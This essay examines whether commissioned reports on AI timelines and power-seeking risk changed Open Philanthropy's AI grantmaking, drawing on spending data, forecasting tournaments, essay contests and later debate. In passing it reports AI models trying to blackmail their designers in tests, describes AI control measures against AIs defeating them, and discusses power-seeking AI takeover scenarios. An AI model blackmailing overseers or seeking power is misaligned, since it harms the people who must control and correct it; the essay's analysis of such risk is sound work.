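No single set of figures covers 2015 to 2026. The public database sorts grants by focus area, and some training for AI safety researchers appears under "capacity building" instead of AI. It generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures, and it can be badly out of date. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) thought the database might be missing as much as half of that year's spending on global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's own recent totals are broader and cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which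 means training people and starting organisations.

| Year | Main AI grants, or a published total | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute | None |
| 2016 | $500,000 to MIRI | None |
| 2017 | $30 million to OpenAI; $3.75 million to MIRI | None |
| 2018 | First class of AI Fellows | None |
| 2019 | $55 million to CSET; more for MIRI and Ought, a research non-profit | Work under way |
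| 2020 | $7.7 million to MIRI | Brain and timelines (September) |
| 2021 | More for CSET; major grants to Redwood Research and MIT | Power-seeking (April) |
| 2022 | More for Redwood Research; pause on most new commitments in November | Carlsmith's revision (May) |
| 2023 | About $46 million, on a narrow count | Takeoff speeds (January); scheming (November) |
| 2024 | $168 million, on the broad count | None |
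| 2025 | $351 million, on the broad count | None |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected, on the broad count | None |

Large multi-year grants make yearly totals jump. The CSET grant comes to $11 million a year if spread evenly, but counting by commitment puts all $55 million in one year and produces a sharp drop in the next.

### A steady rise, then a jump

*Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*, a statistical analysis of 107 grants, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015 to 2021. Spending rose by about $9 million a year. With only seven data points, chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about one time in nine. The size of individual grants had no clear trend.

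The analysis's projections imply average grants of about $31 million a year in 2020 dollars, or roughly $215 million over the seven years, because a fitted line always passes through the average of its data. By spring 2024, Open Philanthropy counted more than $370 million in AI grants since the programme began. That leaves about $155 million since the start of 2022, or around $70 million a year. Extending the old trend line gives $68 million for 2022 and $78 million for 2023.

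On these figures, AI grants grew no faster after the power-seeking report and its revision than the earlier trend predicted. The comparison is rough, because the funder's counts are minimums and not adjusted for inflation. The trend also includes 2021, so it may reflect some effect of the first reports. But if the funder had doubled its AI budget in response to Carlsmith's doubled estimate, the increase should have been visible, and the figures show no such increase. When Open Philanthropy updated its cumulative count in early 2025, the total was only a little over $450 million.

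Spending then rose above the trend. The straight-line projection for 2025 was $105 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million, which is a broader count but more than double the 2024 figure on the same basis. In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

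The jump came about four years after the power-seeking report and three after the revision. Reports can take effect slowly, but with a gap that long, many other things could have caused the jump.

### Changes in what the money bought

The funder also began to support different work. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Karnofsky and Berger, lists major 2021 grants to Redwood Research, a new AI alignment laboratory, and to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on trends in AI and computing. Epoch AI, which started in 2022 and measures such trends, received $6.9 million in April 2023 and later a three-year renewal of $68 million.

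If the reports changed any grants, they were most likely the ones for measuring trends. Cotra had to estimate many of the trends behind her forecast herself, and anyone who had worked through her report would have seen the value of better data. But this is a guess based on the subject matter, and a funder who saw AI companies spending more each year might have wanted the same data without reading her report.

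The link between the scheming report and later grants is harder to establish. Redwood Research became known for "AI control", safety measures designed to work even if an AI is trying to defeat them. That is a natural response to the danger Carlsmith described in November 2023, but Open Philanthropy had already backed Redwood for two years by then. It also had more recent reasons to increase its support. By 2025 some models had tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

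Other new grants became possible only as the technology developed. In 2024, the technical team spent about $25 million on better tests of what AI agents built on language models can do. No funder could have paid for those tests in 2016, whatever it believed about the risk.

### Wealth, markets and the fall of FTX

In May 2022, the month Carlsmith added his higher estimate to the report, Karnofsky and Berger published a plan to double Open Philanthropy's total giving that year and triple it by 2025. The plan covered every cause, and an AI risk estimate would not explain the global health spending in it. Open Philanthropy had recommended about $400 million in 2021, so doubling meant about $800 million, and it tentatively intended $500 million of that for GiveWell's recommended charities, which mostly work on global health.

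The stock market fell soon after the plan was made. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the assets available to the funder lost almost half their value over 2022. Total grants still reached more than $650 million. The allocation to GiveWell was $350 million instead of $500 million, while "longtermist" grants, which include those for AI, grew significantly.

This contrast is the best evidence in the spending record that AI and related causes had become more important to the funder's leaders. A leader who had become more confident that transformative AI was coming might well protect that work when money was short. But the reason Berger gave was that these programmes had matured and could now use more money productively. Until then, he wrote, a shortage of good opportunities had been the main limit on longtermist spending, and a firmer belief in the danger would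 not have created more of them.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt that November, and its charitable arm, the Future Fund, collapsed too. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety between February and August. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments and opened a programme for grantees affected by the collapse. In January, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) announced that the pause was over but that the bar for grants would stay higher. More projects were now competing for Open Philanthropy's money, and it had less to give because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen.

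The effect of Carlsmith's revision is very hard to detect because, six months after he published it, a large rival donor disappeared and the main donors were much poorer. If his new estimate had persuaded the leaders to spend 20% more on AI, these events could have hidden the increase completely.

By 2025 conditions had reversed. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reported that total giving had risen by more than half to over $1 billion, short of the $1.2 billion that tripling would have required. Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $200 million of it. Good Ventures was eager to give faster, and Berger expected the AI boom to create new philanthropists.

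Grants to other causes grew too. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, growing slightly faster than AI grants, and passed $150 million during 2026. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million, partly thanks to Coefficient Giving. None of the long AI reports argued for more spending on malaria. Biosecurity is a weaker comparison because better AI could help people make biological weapons, so shorter AI timelines may have increased the budgets for both causes.

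### Staff, applicants and better AI

Grantmaking also depends on staff. Open Philanthropy grew from just over 40 staff at the start of 2020 to nearly 150 by the end of 2024, but it struggled to hire AI specialists. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) lists more aggressive hiring for work on catastrophic risks among the year's lessons.

A year later, Berger (2025) was blunter in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, calling the funder's rate of spending on technical AI safety research, roughly $50 million committed in 2024, "too slow". He blamed difficulty in finding qualified senior staff and disappointment with earlier technical grants. He also thought the funder had been slow to see that advances in AI were making technical research more worthwhile, since researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems.

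Cotra had managed those technical grants before Peter Favaloro took them over in late 2024, so her views could directly influence them without her first having to persuade Karnofsky. By 2022 she already expected transformative AI sooner than her report had forecast. But this belief did not quickly lead to grants, and the programme grew more slowly than Berger later thought it should have.

Progress in AI also increased the supply of people and projects to fund. Coefficient Giving credits it with bringing many more qualified researchers into safety work and creating political interest that led to new organisations. AI progress therefore made the leaders more worried and also gave them more to fund, and the two effects cannot be separated using grant totals.

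### Did anyone give a report as the reason?

Individual grant announcements are little help in judging whether the reports changed funders' beliefs. A typical one from Open Philanthropy lists the recipient, amount, purpose and focus area in a few sentences. Staff did not use the announcements to explain why AI was dangerous, so they would have had no reason to cite Carlsmith even if he had convinced them.

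Karnofsky and Berger listed the power-seeking report under published research in the same annual review that announced the plan to double giving, but they did not connect the report to the plan. In his reviews of 2022 and 2024, Berger attributed changes in spending to markets, opportunities, staffing and AI progress. When he defended the AI programme in March 2025, he quoted Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10% and called that early view "very prescient", but he did not mention Cotra's forecast or Carlsmith's probabilities.

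In their history of the programme, Berger and Oehlsen also returned to the 2016 estimate and described what had changed since: faster AI, wider agreement among experts, evidence of misbehaviour in real systems and competition between governments. They did list frameworks for forecasting timelines and takeoff speeds among the kinds of work they valued. That fairly describes what Cotra and Davidson produced, but valuing such work is different from saying that it changed a budget.

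The funder explained its 2026 expansion partly by a change of belief. The leader of its AI grantmaking had come to expect transformative AI sooner, citing rapid progress, AI agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies, and daily experience of using AI. Beliefs about timelines evidently can affect how much this funder spends. In March 2025, Berger called it an open question whether Good Ventures should spend significantly faster now that timelines seemed shorter. But the evidence that leaders cited came from the technology rather than from commissioned reports.

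People who write annual reviews tend to mention recent events, and a report that readers absorbed in 2021 may have become so familiar by 2025 that nobody thought to credit it. Such a report could also have prepared leaders to take the new models seriously. Someone who had studied Cotra's forecast would have known that cheaper training implied earlier dates, and might have reacted to ChatGPT faster than others.

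### What the funder would have spent otherwise

Comparing grants before and after the reports cannot show how much Open Philanthropy would have given to AI without them, because the reports might have prevented a cut. Suppose that by 2020 the leaders had begun to doubt the 2016 estimate, and would have halved the AI budget if Cotra had found nothing to support it. Her report would then have preserved tens of millions of dollars a year for the field, but grants would have continued on their old trend, as they did. Nothing suggests that the leaders had such doubts.

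A similar foundation that received no reports would make a better comparison, but none of this size existed. The next largest donor to AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, began making grants only in 2019 and had given about $53 million by the time *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* came out. Its backers could also read everything Open Philanthropy published.

The division of money between causes was the decision most likely to have depended on the reports. In his review of 2019, Karnofsky had called the team's work crucial to it. In autumn 2022 the leaders decided to reopen the question, aiming to agree on a new "house view" by the end of 2023. Up to then, about 70% of the funder's money had gone to global health and wellbeing and 30% to longtermist causes. In its review of 2023, Coefficient Giving linked the resulting expansion of its work on catastrophic risks to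 two chaotic years in the economy. Staff papers for that decision would be better evidence than any grant total, especially a draft budget showing how the split would change if the risk from AI were 1% or 20%.

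## How funders responded to outside challenges

Between 2021 and 2023, Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers, professional forecasters and the public to critique its views on AI. Most of the reviewers and forecasters estimated a lower risk than Carlsmith had, and all six winners of an essay contest were more sceptical than the funder's staff. Carlsmith said the forecasters had changed his view somewhat, and the contest's organiser said the winning essays had not changed the judges' views much, but neither gave figures.

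A funder can reasonably keep its views after hearing its critics if their arguments are poor or it had already taken them into account. It can also pay for criticism that it doesn't intend to act on.

### The reviews of the power-seeking report

Reviewers of Carlsmith's 2021 report filled in a questionnaire for Nick Beckstead, in which they criticised each of its six premises and gave each one a rough probability. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews, some with his replies. An economist who studies AI wrote another review but declined to make it public in that format.

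The reviewers included people who were already very worried, such as Soares and Kokotajlo, and known doubters such as Garfinkel. They also included several academic philosophers, a computer scientist and a software engineer from an AI research team. Their estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Carlsmith later added two reviews, with estimates of 12% and 30%, which raised the median from 2% to just under 3%.

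Reviewers could reach the same total for very different reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that developers would be able to build the dangerous kind of system by 2070, but a 95% chance of serious damage if they built it and it was hard to make safe. The engineer put those chances at 90% and 10%, expecting developers to learn from small accidents how to prevent large ones. A funder persuaded by Wallace could reasonably wait, while one persuaded by the engineer might pay for better ways to detect and report small accidents.

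Leopold Aschenbrenner put the risk at 0.5%. In his review, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021), he argued that a dangerous AI would appear in a world already full of other capable AI systems, and that competition usually keeps powerful, badly motivated agents in check, giving China and Amazon as examples. If an AI began causing havoc, people could use other AIs to fight it, intercept shipments of computer chips or destroy data centres. He also thought societies were too cautious about new technology rather than too reckless. In 2020, for example, no country had deliberately infected volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines faster.

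Carlsmith answered each point. He wrote that humans compete with one another too, but chimpanzees have still lost control of their future to humans as a whole. If nobody had worked out how to make AI systems safe, they would all share the same fault, and using some to fight others would give more power to machines that nobody could trust. He considered such measures a temporary fix at best. He accepted that society's caution was worth keeping in mind, and said it would be a great comfort if AIs that make plans turned out to have no advantage over simpler tools.

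Carlsmith clearly took Aschenbrenner's review seriously. But they disagreed mainly about how well institutions would cope with events nobody had yet seen, and neither had evidence that would compel the other to change his mind. Aschenbrenner also asked how much of the risk a few more decades of technical work could remove. A grantmaker might need that answer more than an estimate of the total risk, but Carlsmith replied that the question was outside the project's scope.

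Other reviewers thought Carlsmith was too optimistic. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland argued that Carlsmith had nudged people towards low estimates by listing the steps to catastrophe instead of the steps to lasting safety. When Carlsmith revised his estimate in 2022, he moved it closer to these reviewers' estimates and further from the typical reviewer's.

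### Superforecasters on the six premises

Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about the near future. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund arranged for Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to ask superforecasters about Carlsmith's premises, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed. Twenty-one superforecasters first answered alone. They and some others then questioned one another on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their medians with his 2021 figures.

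| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build the systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
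| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' median probabilities for the first three premises multiply to about 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But their medians for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They expected developers to be able to build hard-to-control systems, but expected people to stop those systems before they took over.

The forecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%. That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the medians of separate answers need not multiply to the median of the totals, but it makes the 1% less precise than it looks. In answer to another question, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6% if AGI arrived by 2070.

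Carlsmith's own estimate was above 10% by then, so the gap was at least tenfold. He wrote that he had not "updated heavily". The written reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions. He had also already considered that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

The last reason is sound if he really did expect the result. Suppose he had thought there was an 80% chance that the superforecasters would come out lower than him, and would have raised his estimate from 10% to 14% if they hadn't. The two possible outcomes have to average 10%, so the lower result should have taken him only to 9%:

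(0.8 × 9%) + (0.2 × 14%) = 10%

He acknowledged that a higher result would have made him more confident, and so that the lower one had to count against his view. But he had not written down a forecast beforehand, and only thought in hindsight that he would have considered a lower result more likely.

His judgement that the reviews were unpersuasive is a weaker reason to discount the forecasters' views than it seems. As he pointed out, forecasters may be better than other people mainly at weighing familiar considerations against one another, and that skill may not show in their written arguments. He had a better case for discounting their views on the sixth premise, because whether it would be a catastrophe for AI to replace humanity in power is largely an ethical question, on which a record of predicting elections gives nobody special authority.

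### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a larger exercise from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. It could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, so it rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. It also gave prizes for well-argued explanations. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports the following medians for 2100.

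| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Neither outcome matches Carlsmith's, because an AI could take power permanently and leave billions of people alive. The two groups' estimates can still be compared with each other, and they remained several times apart after months of a tournament designed to reward persuasion. The gap did not close when a survey after the tournament asked both groups to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Superforecasters then put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%.

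Participants may have argued less than the tournament's name suggests. One of them, commenting on Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters, said that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup and that most superforecasters had not engaged deeply with the arguments. If so, the tournament was more a large survey of opinion than a test of whether the case for worry holds up in debate.

The Forecasting Research Institute later tested this by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI and having them look for the questions most likely to change one another's minds by 2030. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Ted Sanders, one of two subject experts among the sceptics, wrote that many hours of research and debate had not changed his side's views. The organisers had chosen people for their disagreement, so these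 participants were probably harder to persuade than most.

Tournament participants who were sceptical of the risk still supported AI safety work. When asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on existential risks, or how to allocate the time of 100 extra researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception came after the tournament, when the institute asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks, and the superforecasters ranked AI second to nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy could therefore have accepted much lower estimates of the danger and still thought AI the best use of additional money.

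In September 2023, Jason Schukraft of Open Philanthropy called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview" and announced a $75,000 prize for the institute (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research. Schukraft did not say whether the challenge had changed anyone's estimate.

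### The 2023 essay contest

Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views, described in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023). Entrants were asked how likely AGI was by January 2043 and, if it arrived by 2070, how likely it was that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe. A panel of employees would award $225,000, giving two-thirds of the marks for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs and one-third for clarifying concepts. The contest drew 135 entries, and Schukraft later announced the results.

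The announcement gave the judges' probabilities in advance. They ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second, so an essay could have challenged the panel by arguing for either higher or lower probabilities.

All the prizes went to essays on the sceptical side. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared a first prize for arguing that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years. If investors had expected it, they would have saved less, since they would soon be either much richer or dead, and interest rates would have been higher. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden leap in AI's abilities that its makers could not control. One of the remaining winners argued that deceptive AI was less than 1% likely by default, and another that AI trained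 to imitate people would probably be safe. The others used comparisons with past events and a new way of combining forecasters' estimates.

When a reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft answered that the winning essays had not moved the judges "a ton". He added that staff opinions varied and that different employees might have chosen different winners. Another reader, Shay Ben-Moshe, asked whether any entry had changed a judge's estimate, altered its range or clarified a concept, as the rules had anticipated. The discussion contains no reply from Schukraft. Open Philanthropy had published the judges' ranges before the contest and could easily have published them again afterwards.

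#### Did the judges favour one direction?

Two years later, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of letting mistaken, overly relaxed forecasts control its funding. In the discussion of that post, he said the contest had predictably given all its money to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk, even though reality was moving the other way. He argued that the funder wanted to look open to daring criticism but rewarded only people who told it to worry even less.

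Schukraft had already written in 2023 that it was not surprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy's staff, since the contest was looking for the best challenges to the organisation's views. This is only a partial explanation, because someone who thought catastrophe 90% likely would also have been challenging a panel whose highest estimate was about 50%. Two essays that challenged the panel from this direction did not win. Greg Colbourn's, listed on the forum's page for the contest, *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, argued that doom is the default outcome of AGI. Marius Hobbhahn's listed disagreements with Cotra's report that led to shorter timelines.

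If the strong entries had been evenly split between scepticism and worry, the chance of six sceptical winners would have been about 1.6%. If three-quarters of them were sceptical, it would have been about 18%. Open Philanthropy did not publish the mix, so the result does not prove that the judges were biased. Sceptical entrants may also have found it easier to write something new, since the judges had probably heard most of the arguments for worry from colleagues.

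The funder paid prizes for arguments that its AI programme mattered less than its staff believed. This is some evidence against the view that it simply wanted approval for the programme.

#### Who should judge a funder's critics?

Thorstad, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, predicted this kind of outcome in a comment on the contest announcement. He said many social scientists would expect such an exercise mainly to confirm the group's views, and he wanted the panel to include outside scientists and policymakers. Schukraft shared his concern about groupthink but replied that outsiders would find it harder to represent the beliefs the contest was meant to test.

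There was a case for both outside judges and the funder's own employees. Outside judges might have chosen an essay that didn't persuade the people who made the grants, who would then have learned nothing from awarding the prize. But employees may miss a good argument because it rests on assumptions they don't share. Another commenter suggested that the funder could agree in advance to act on the judgement of a diverse panel, which would have been a much larger commitment than a prize.

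Several readers thought the winning essays were poor, which would explain why they had so little effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, stood by an earlier rebuttal of the essay on interest rates. Its main objection was that investors had barely thought about transformative AI, so market prices held little information about it. Sanders disagreed, arguing that people with a lot of money at stake had strong reasons to get the answer right, so their indifference was at least some evidence. Jaime Sevilla criticized another winning essay for treating the forecasts at each stage of an AI catastrophe as independent, which can make the risk look too small.

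### The Future Fund's thresholds

In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (September 2022) published their current estimates and the alternative estimates that would significantly change the fund's thinking about AI.

| Claim | Current estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AGI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
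| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

Anyone whose published analysis moved an estimate to a threshold would win $500,000. The prize was $1.5 million for moving either of the first two estimates below 3% or above 75%. The organisers thought it "really possible" that their interest in AI was a misguided sideshow, or that they should be focusing on it even more. They said they would change how they spent hundreds of millions of dollars in either case.

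The fund also acknowledged that entrants might not trust people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI to admit a mistake. A panel of superforecasters would therefore review some entries independently, and could trigger a prize of $200,000 or more for an argument the fund had wrongly rejected. Open Philanthropy's contest did not have these thresholds or an outside panel.

The estimates were Beckstead's own. He had left Open Philanthropy to lead the fund, and drew heavily on the reports he had helped oversee. He found Carlsmith's probabilities reasonable, though perhaps a little low overall, and used Davidson's 8% as one of his starting points on timelines. This is some evidence that the reports informed a second funder, but the two organisations were hardly independent. Beckstead also wrote that the existing reviews of Carlsmith's report had been helpful to varying degrees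 but would not have won a large prize, so by his own standard none of them had changed his views much.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who commented on the announcement, explained why a funder might care only about large changes in its probability estimates. Suppose a funder divides its money between preparing for early AI and for late AI in proportion to their probabilities. If its estimate for early AI rises from 50% to 51%, it moves 1% of its money, and each dollar it moves does only slightly more good than before. If the estimate rises to 60%, it moves ten times as much money and gains about ten times as much per dollar on average, so the total benefit is roughly 100 times as great. The calculation depends on extra spending on either scenario becoming less useful at a particular rate, but it shows how judges could learn something from an essay and still have little reason to change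 a grant.

Michael Dickens pointed out that, under the thresholds, someone who proved that another cause deserved the money more would win none of the large prizes. An argument that money could do little to reduce the risk would not count either, although it should affect grants just as much as a lower probability would. Others thought three months was too short to develop a new argument, or did not know which of Beckstead's beliefs they needed to challenge.

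The commenter nostalgebraist asked why experts should bother to enter when earlier reviews had changed so little. Two of the academic economists who reviewed Davidson's report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy considered growth of 30% a year very unlikely, and one put the chance at about 0%. Davidson replied that he had answered each reviewer and that the reviews were more positive overall than this suggested. He wrote that they had helped him go from worrying that he had missed some big consideration to knowing why certain experts disagreed.

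The reviews therefore left Davidson more confident, even though some reviewers rejected his conclusion. That can be reasonable if he had feared that economists knew of a fatal objection, and they examined the report without raising one. But a funder will become more confident whatever its reviewers write if it treats agreement as support and disagreement as proof that it now understands the objections.

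FTX went bankrupt in November, seven weeks after the prize was announced, and the Future Fund's staff resigned, so it is unknown whether the prize would have led the fund to act differently. Beckstead added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid and encouraged entrants to send their work to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had announced that month that it would hold its own contest, and it praised the Future Fund's openness to criticism.

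The superforecasters later put the probability of a catastrophe following AGI at 6%, just below the fund's lower threshold of 7%. That estimate would not have won the prize automatically, because the critic had to change Beckstead's mind. But if Beckstead had kept his own estimate at 15% after such a result, he would have had to explain why, with large grants at stake.

### Weak criticism or insulated beliefs?

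On timelines, later events support the view that the criticism was weak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups did badly on AI. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. Language models did much better than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

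The superforecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a commenter recalled the superforecasters' 2022 prediction that the most expensive training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, rising to only $300 million by 2050. Cotra had predicted runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Yudkowsky suspected that forecasters might have sensed which answers Open Philanthropy wanted, but the commenter argued that forecasters trying to please it would have predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did.

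Open Philanthropy would have made its forecasts worse by deferring to critics who expected slow progress. Critics who thought its timelines were too long deserved more attention. In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo gave 2030 as his median date for the kind of AI that worried Carlsmith, and Hobbhahn's losing essay urged readers of Cotra's report to put more weight on early dates. Open Philanthropy's staff later shortened their own timelines, mostly in response to progress in the technology.

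Test scores are much weaker evidence about whether people could contain a dangerous AI, the question on which the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed most. The superforecasters thought it more likely than he did that developers would be able to build such systems by 2070. Their mistakes about the speed of progress cast some doubt on their optimism, since faster progress leaves less time to correct failures. But the pessimists have not been proved right about catastrophe either. A world with a 1% risk of catastrophe by 2070 could look much the same in 2026 as one with a 30% risk.

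Open Philanthropy's beliefs do look partly insulated from outsiders' lower estimates. Carlsmith doubted long-range forecasts and expected disagreement, and both reasons would have applied to almost any low estimate from almost any group. The funder also never said publicly what result would make it spend less on AI. Its staff did change their minds when an argument persuaded them or the technology surprised them. Carlsmith doubled his estimate after publishing it, and he answered Aschenbrenner's objections in detail. But staff gave much less weight to the mere fact that outsiders had reached lower numbers.

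That policy is sensible when applied to people who have spent only a few hours on the subject, but harder to defend when applied to the sceptics in the later debate, who spent many hours discussing the subject with people who disagreed and still put the risk near 0.1%.

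## What staff and critics later said about the reports' influence

In December 2025, a month after Open Philanthropy changed its name, Yudkowsky invited its staff and their friends to contradict his view of its history. He believed the organisation had expected powerful AI too late and underestimated its danger, and that these beliefs had controlled its grants. His main examples were Cotra's forecast, with a median about 30 years away, and Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate, which he blamed on the Multiple Stage Fallacy.

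Karnofsky replied, as did several people who had worked with the funder or received money from it. Some of them described colleagues and advisers whose views were more pessimistic than those in the reports. If they are right, the reports may have done little to change or confirm what insiders believed, and may instead have shown outsiders a milder view than many insiders held.

### The charge

Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra and Carlsmith represented the funder's view, and that MIRI should expect decisions about its funding to rest on roughly those premises. He gave no names or dates. Carlsmith published his report in April 2021, so the conversation probably took place after MIRI received its $7.7 million grant in 2020.

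Even if this recollection is exact, staff who call a report representative may mean only that its author agrees with them. That would be at least as consistent with the reports confirming beliefs as with changing them. Yudkowsky blamed the people who selected and rewarded the authors more than the authors themselves. Owen Cotton-Barratt described the reports as earnest attempts to work out what was true and let others engage with the reasoning. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff were earnest, but thought they had not realised how hard it is to keep one's beliefs from drifting towards what pleases funders and friends.

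He said that to change his mind, someone would have to show that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people who expected AI within 30 years or put the risk of ruin above 10% had controlled substantial funding, or that the funder had put its reputation behind such views. In his view, inviting dissenters to give talks did not count, and neither did conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared that concession to a man in an expensive suit standing up on a sinking ship, just as passengers start to look for the lifeboats, and announcing a 10% chance that it will sink within a week.

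One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the funder had also planned for AI arriving early. Yudkowsky answered that such planning excused the man in the suit, who represents the funder in the post's ship analogy, only if the passengers would have done worse without him, and Yudkowsky doubted that they would have. The commenter replied that the analogy was poor because the man would also have to be one of the main people on board preparing for the ship to sink early.

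### What the grantmakers believed and what they funded

That commenter contradicted the charge most directly. The commenter thought that most people at Open Philanthropy who made grants because of AI risk had put the chance of an AI takeover higher than Carlsmith did, and the commenter had found his paper "silly at the time". Most of the money for AI safety had also gone to work aimed at scenarios with risk above 10% and timelines shorter than 30 years.

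The second claim is easy to mistake for support for the first. A funder may aim its grants at a scenario it considers unlikely, if money would do more good there. Suppose there is a 15% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2036, and preparing for an early arrival does ten times as much good, if AI does come early, as preparing for a late one does if it comes late. The expected benefits per dollar are

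early: 0.15 × 10 = 1.5

late: 0.85 × 1 = 0.85

so the money should go to preparing for early AI. The same is true at any probability above one in eleven, or about 9%. A funder that reasoned this way would have made the same grants whether it believed the 15% in Cotra's report or the 35% she gave two years later.

Another commenter, who had worked at CHAI, a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, made the same point about technical research. The commenter said the funder's beliefs about AI timelines and risk had made little difference to those grants, because people nearly always prefer to work on the earlier and more dangerous scenarios, which they have a better chance of influencing. If so, Yudkowsky was wrong that complacent estimates determined the grants, but the reports also had less influence on them.

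The former CHAI researcher partly agreed with Yudkowsky about the beliefs themselves. The researcher wrote that anyone who had to assign a view to the organisation in about 2020 would have chosen a median roughly 30 years away and a risk of ruin of about 10%. This is compatible with the claim that most grantmakers put the risk above Carlsmith's 5%. It is also right at the limit of what Yudkowsky considered complacent.

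Yudkowsky thought the funder's stated views did harm even where it hedged against being wrong. He argued that researchers know who pays them, so a grantmaker who says that AI is probably far off and survivable will get papers that make matters worse. The former CHAI researcher remembered staff trying hard not to influence grantees in this way. One staff member frustrated the researcher by refusing to share their view on a question, so that grantees would not adapt their own opinions to it. The two accounts may differ because staff were open with MIRI and guarded with CHAI, or because different employees behaved differently.

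### Karnofsky's account of his own estimates

Karnofsky oversaw the funder's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, so his recollection matters more than most. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he quoted a post with the odds on AI timelines he had published in 2021, and wrote that it described his state of mind that November and "broadly for several years before that too".

That remark bears on whether Cotra's report raised his long-range estimate or only prompted him to write it down. Several years before November 2021 would be about 2018, before she had started the report. If his memory is right, he already thought then that transformative AI was about as likely as not by 2060, and her report did not change his central estimate.

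It could still have made him more certain. But the post he quoted also gives wide ranges for the estimates from other people that he could sympathise with. For 2060, he would have accepted anything from 25% to 75%. For 2036, he could understand someone who said 40% or 50%, but not less than 10%. A year after Cotra's draft, he was firm about little except the lower limit he had set in 2016.

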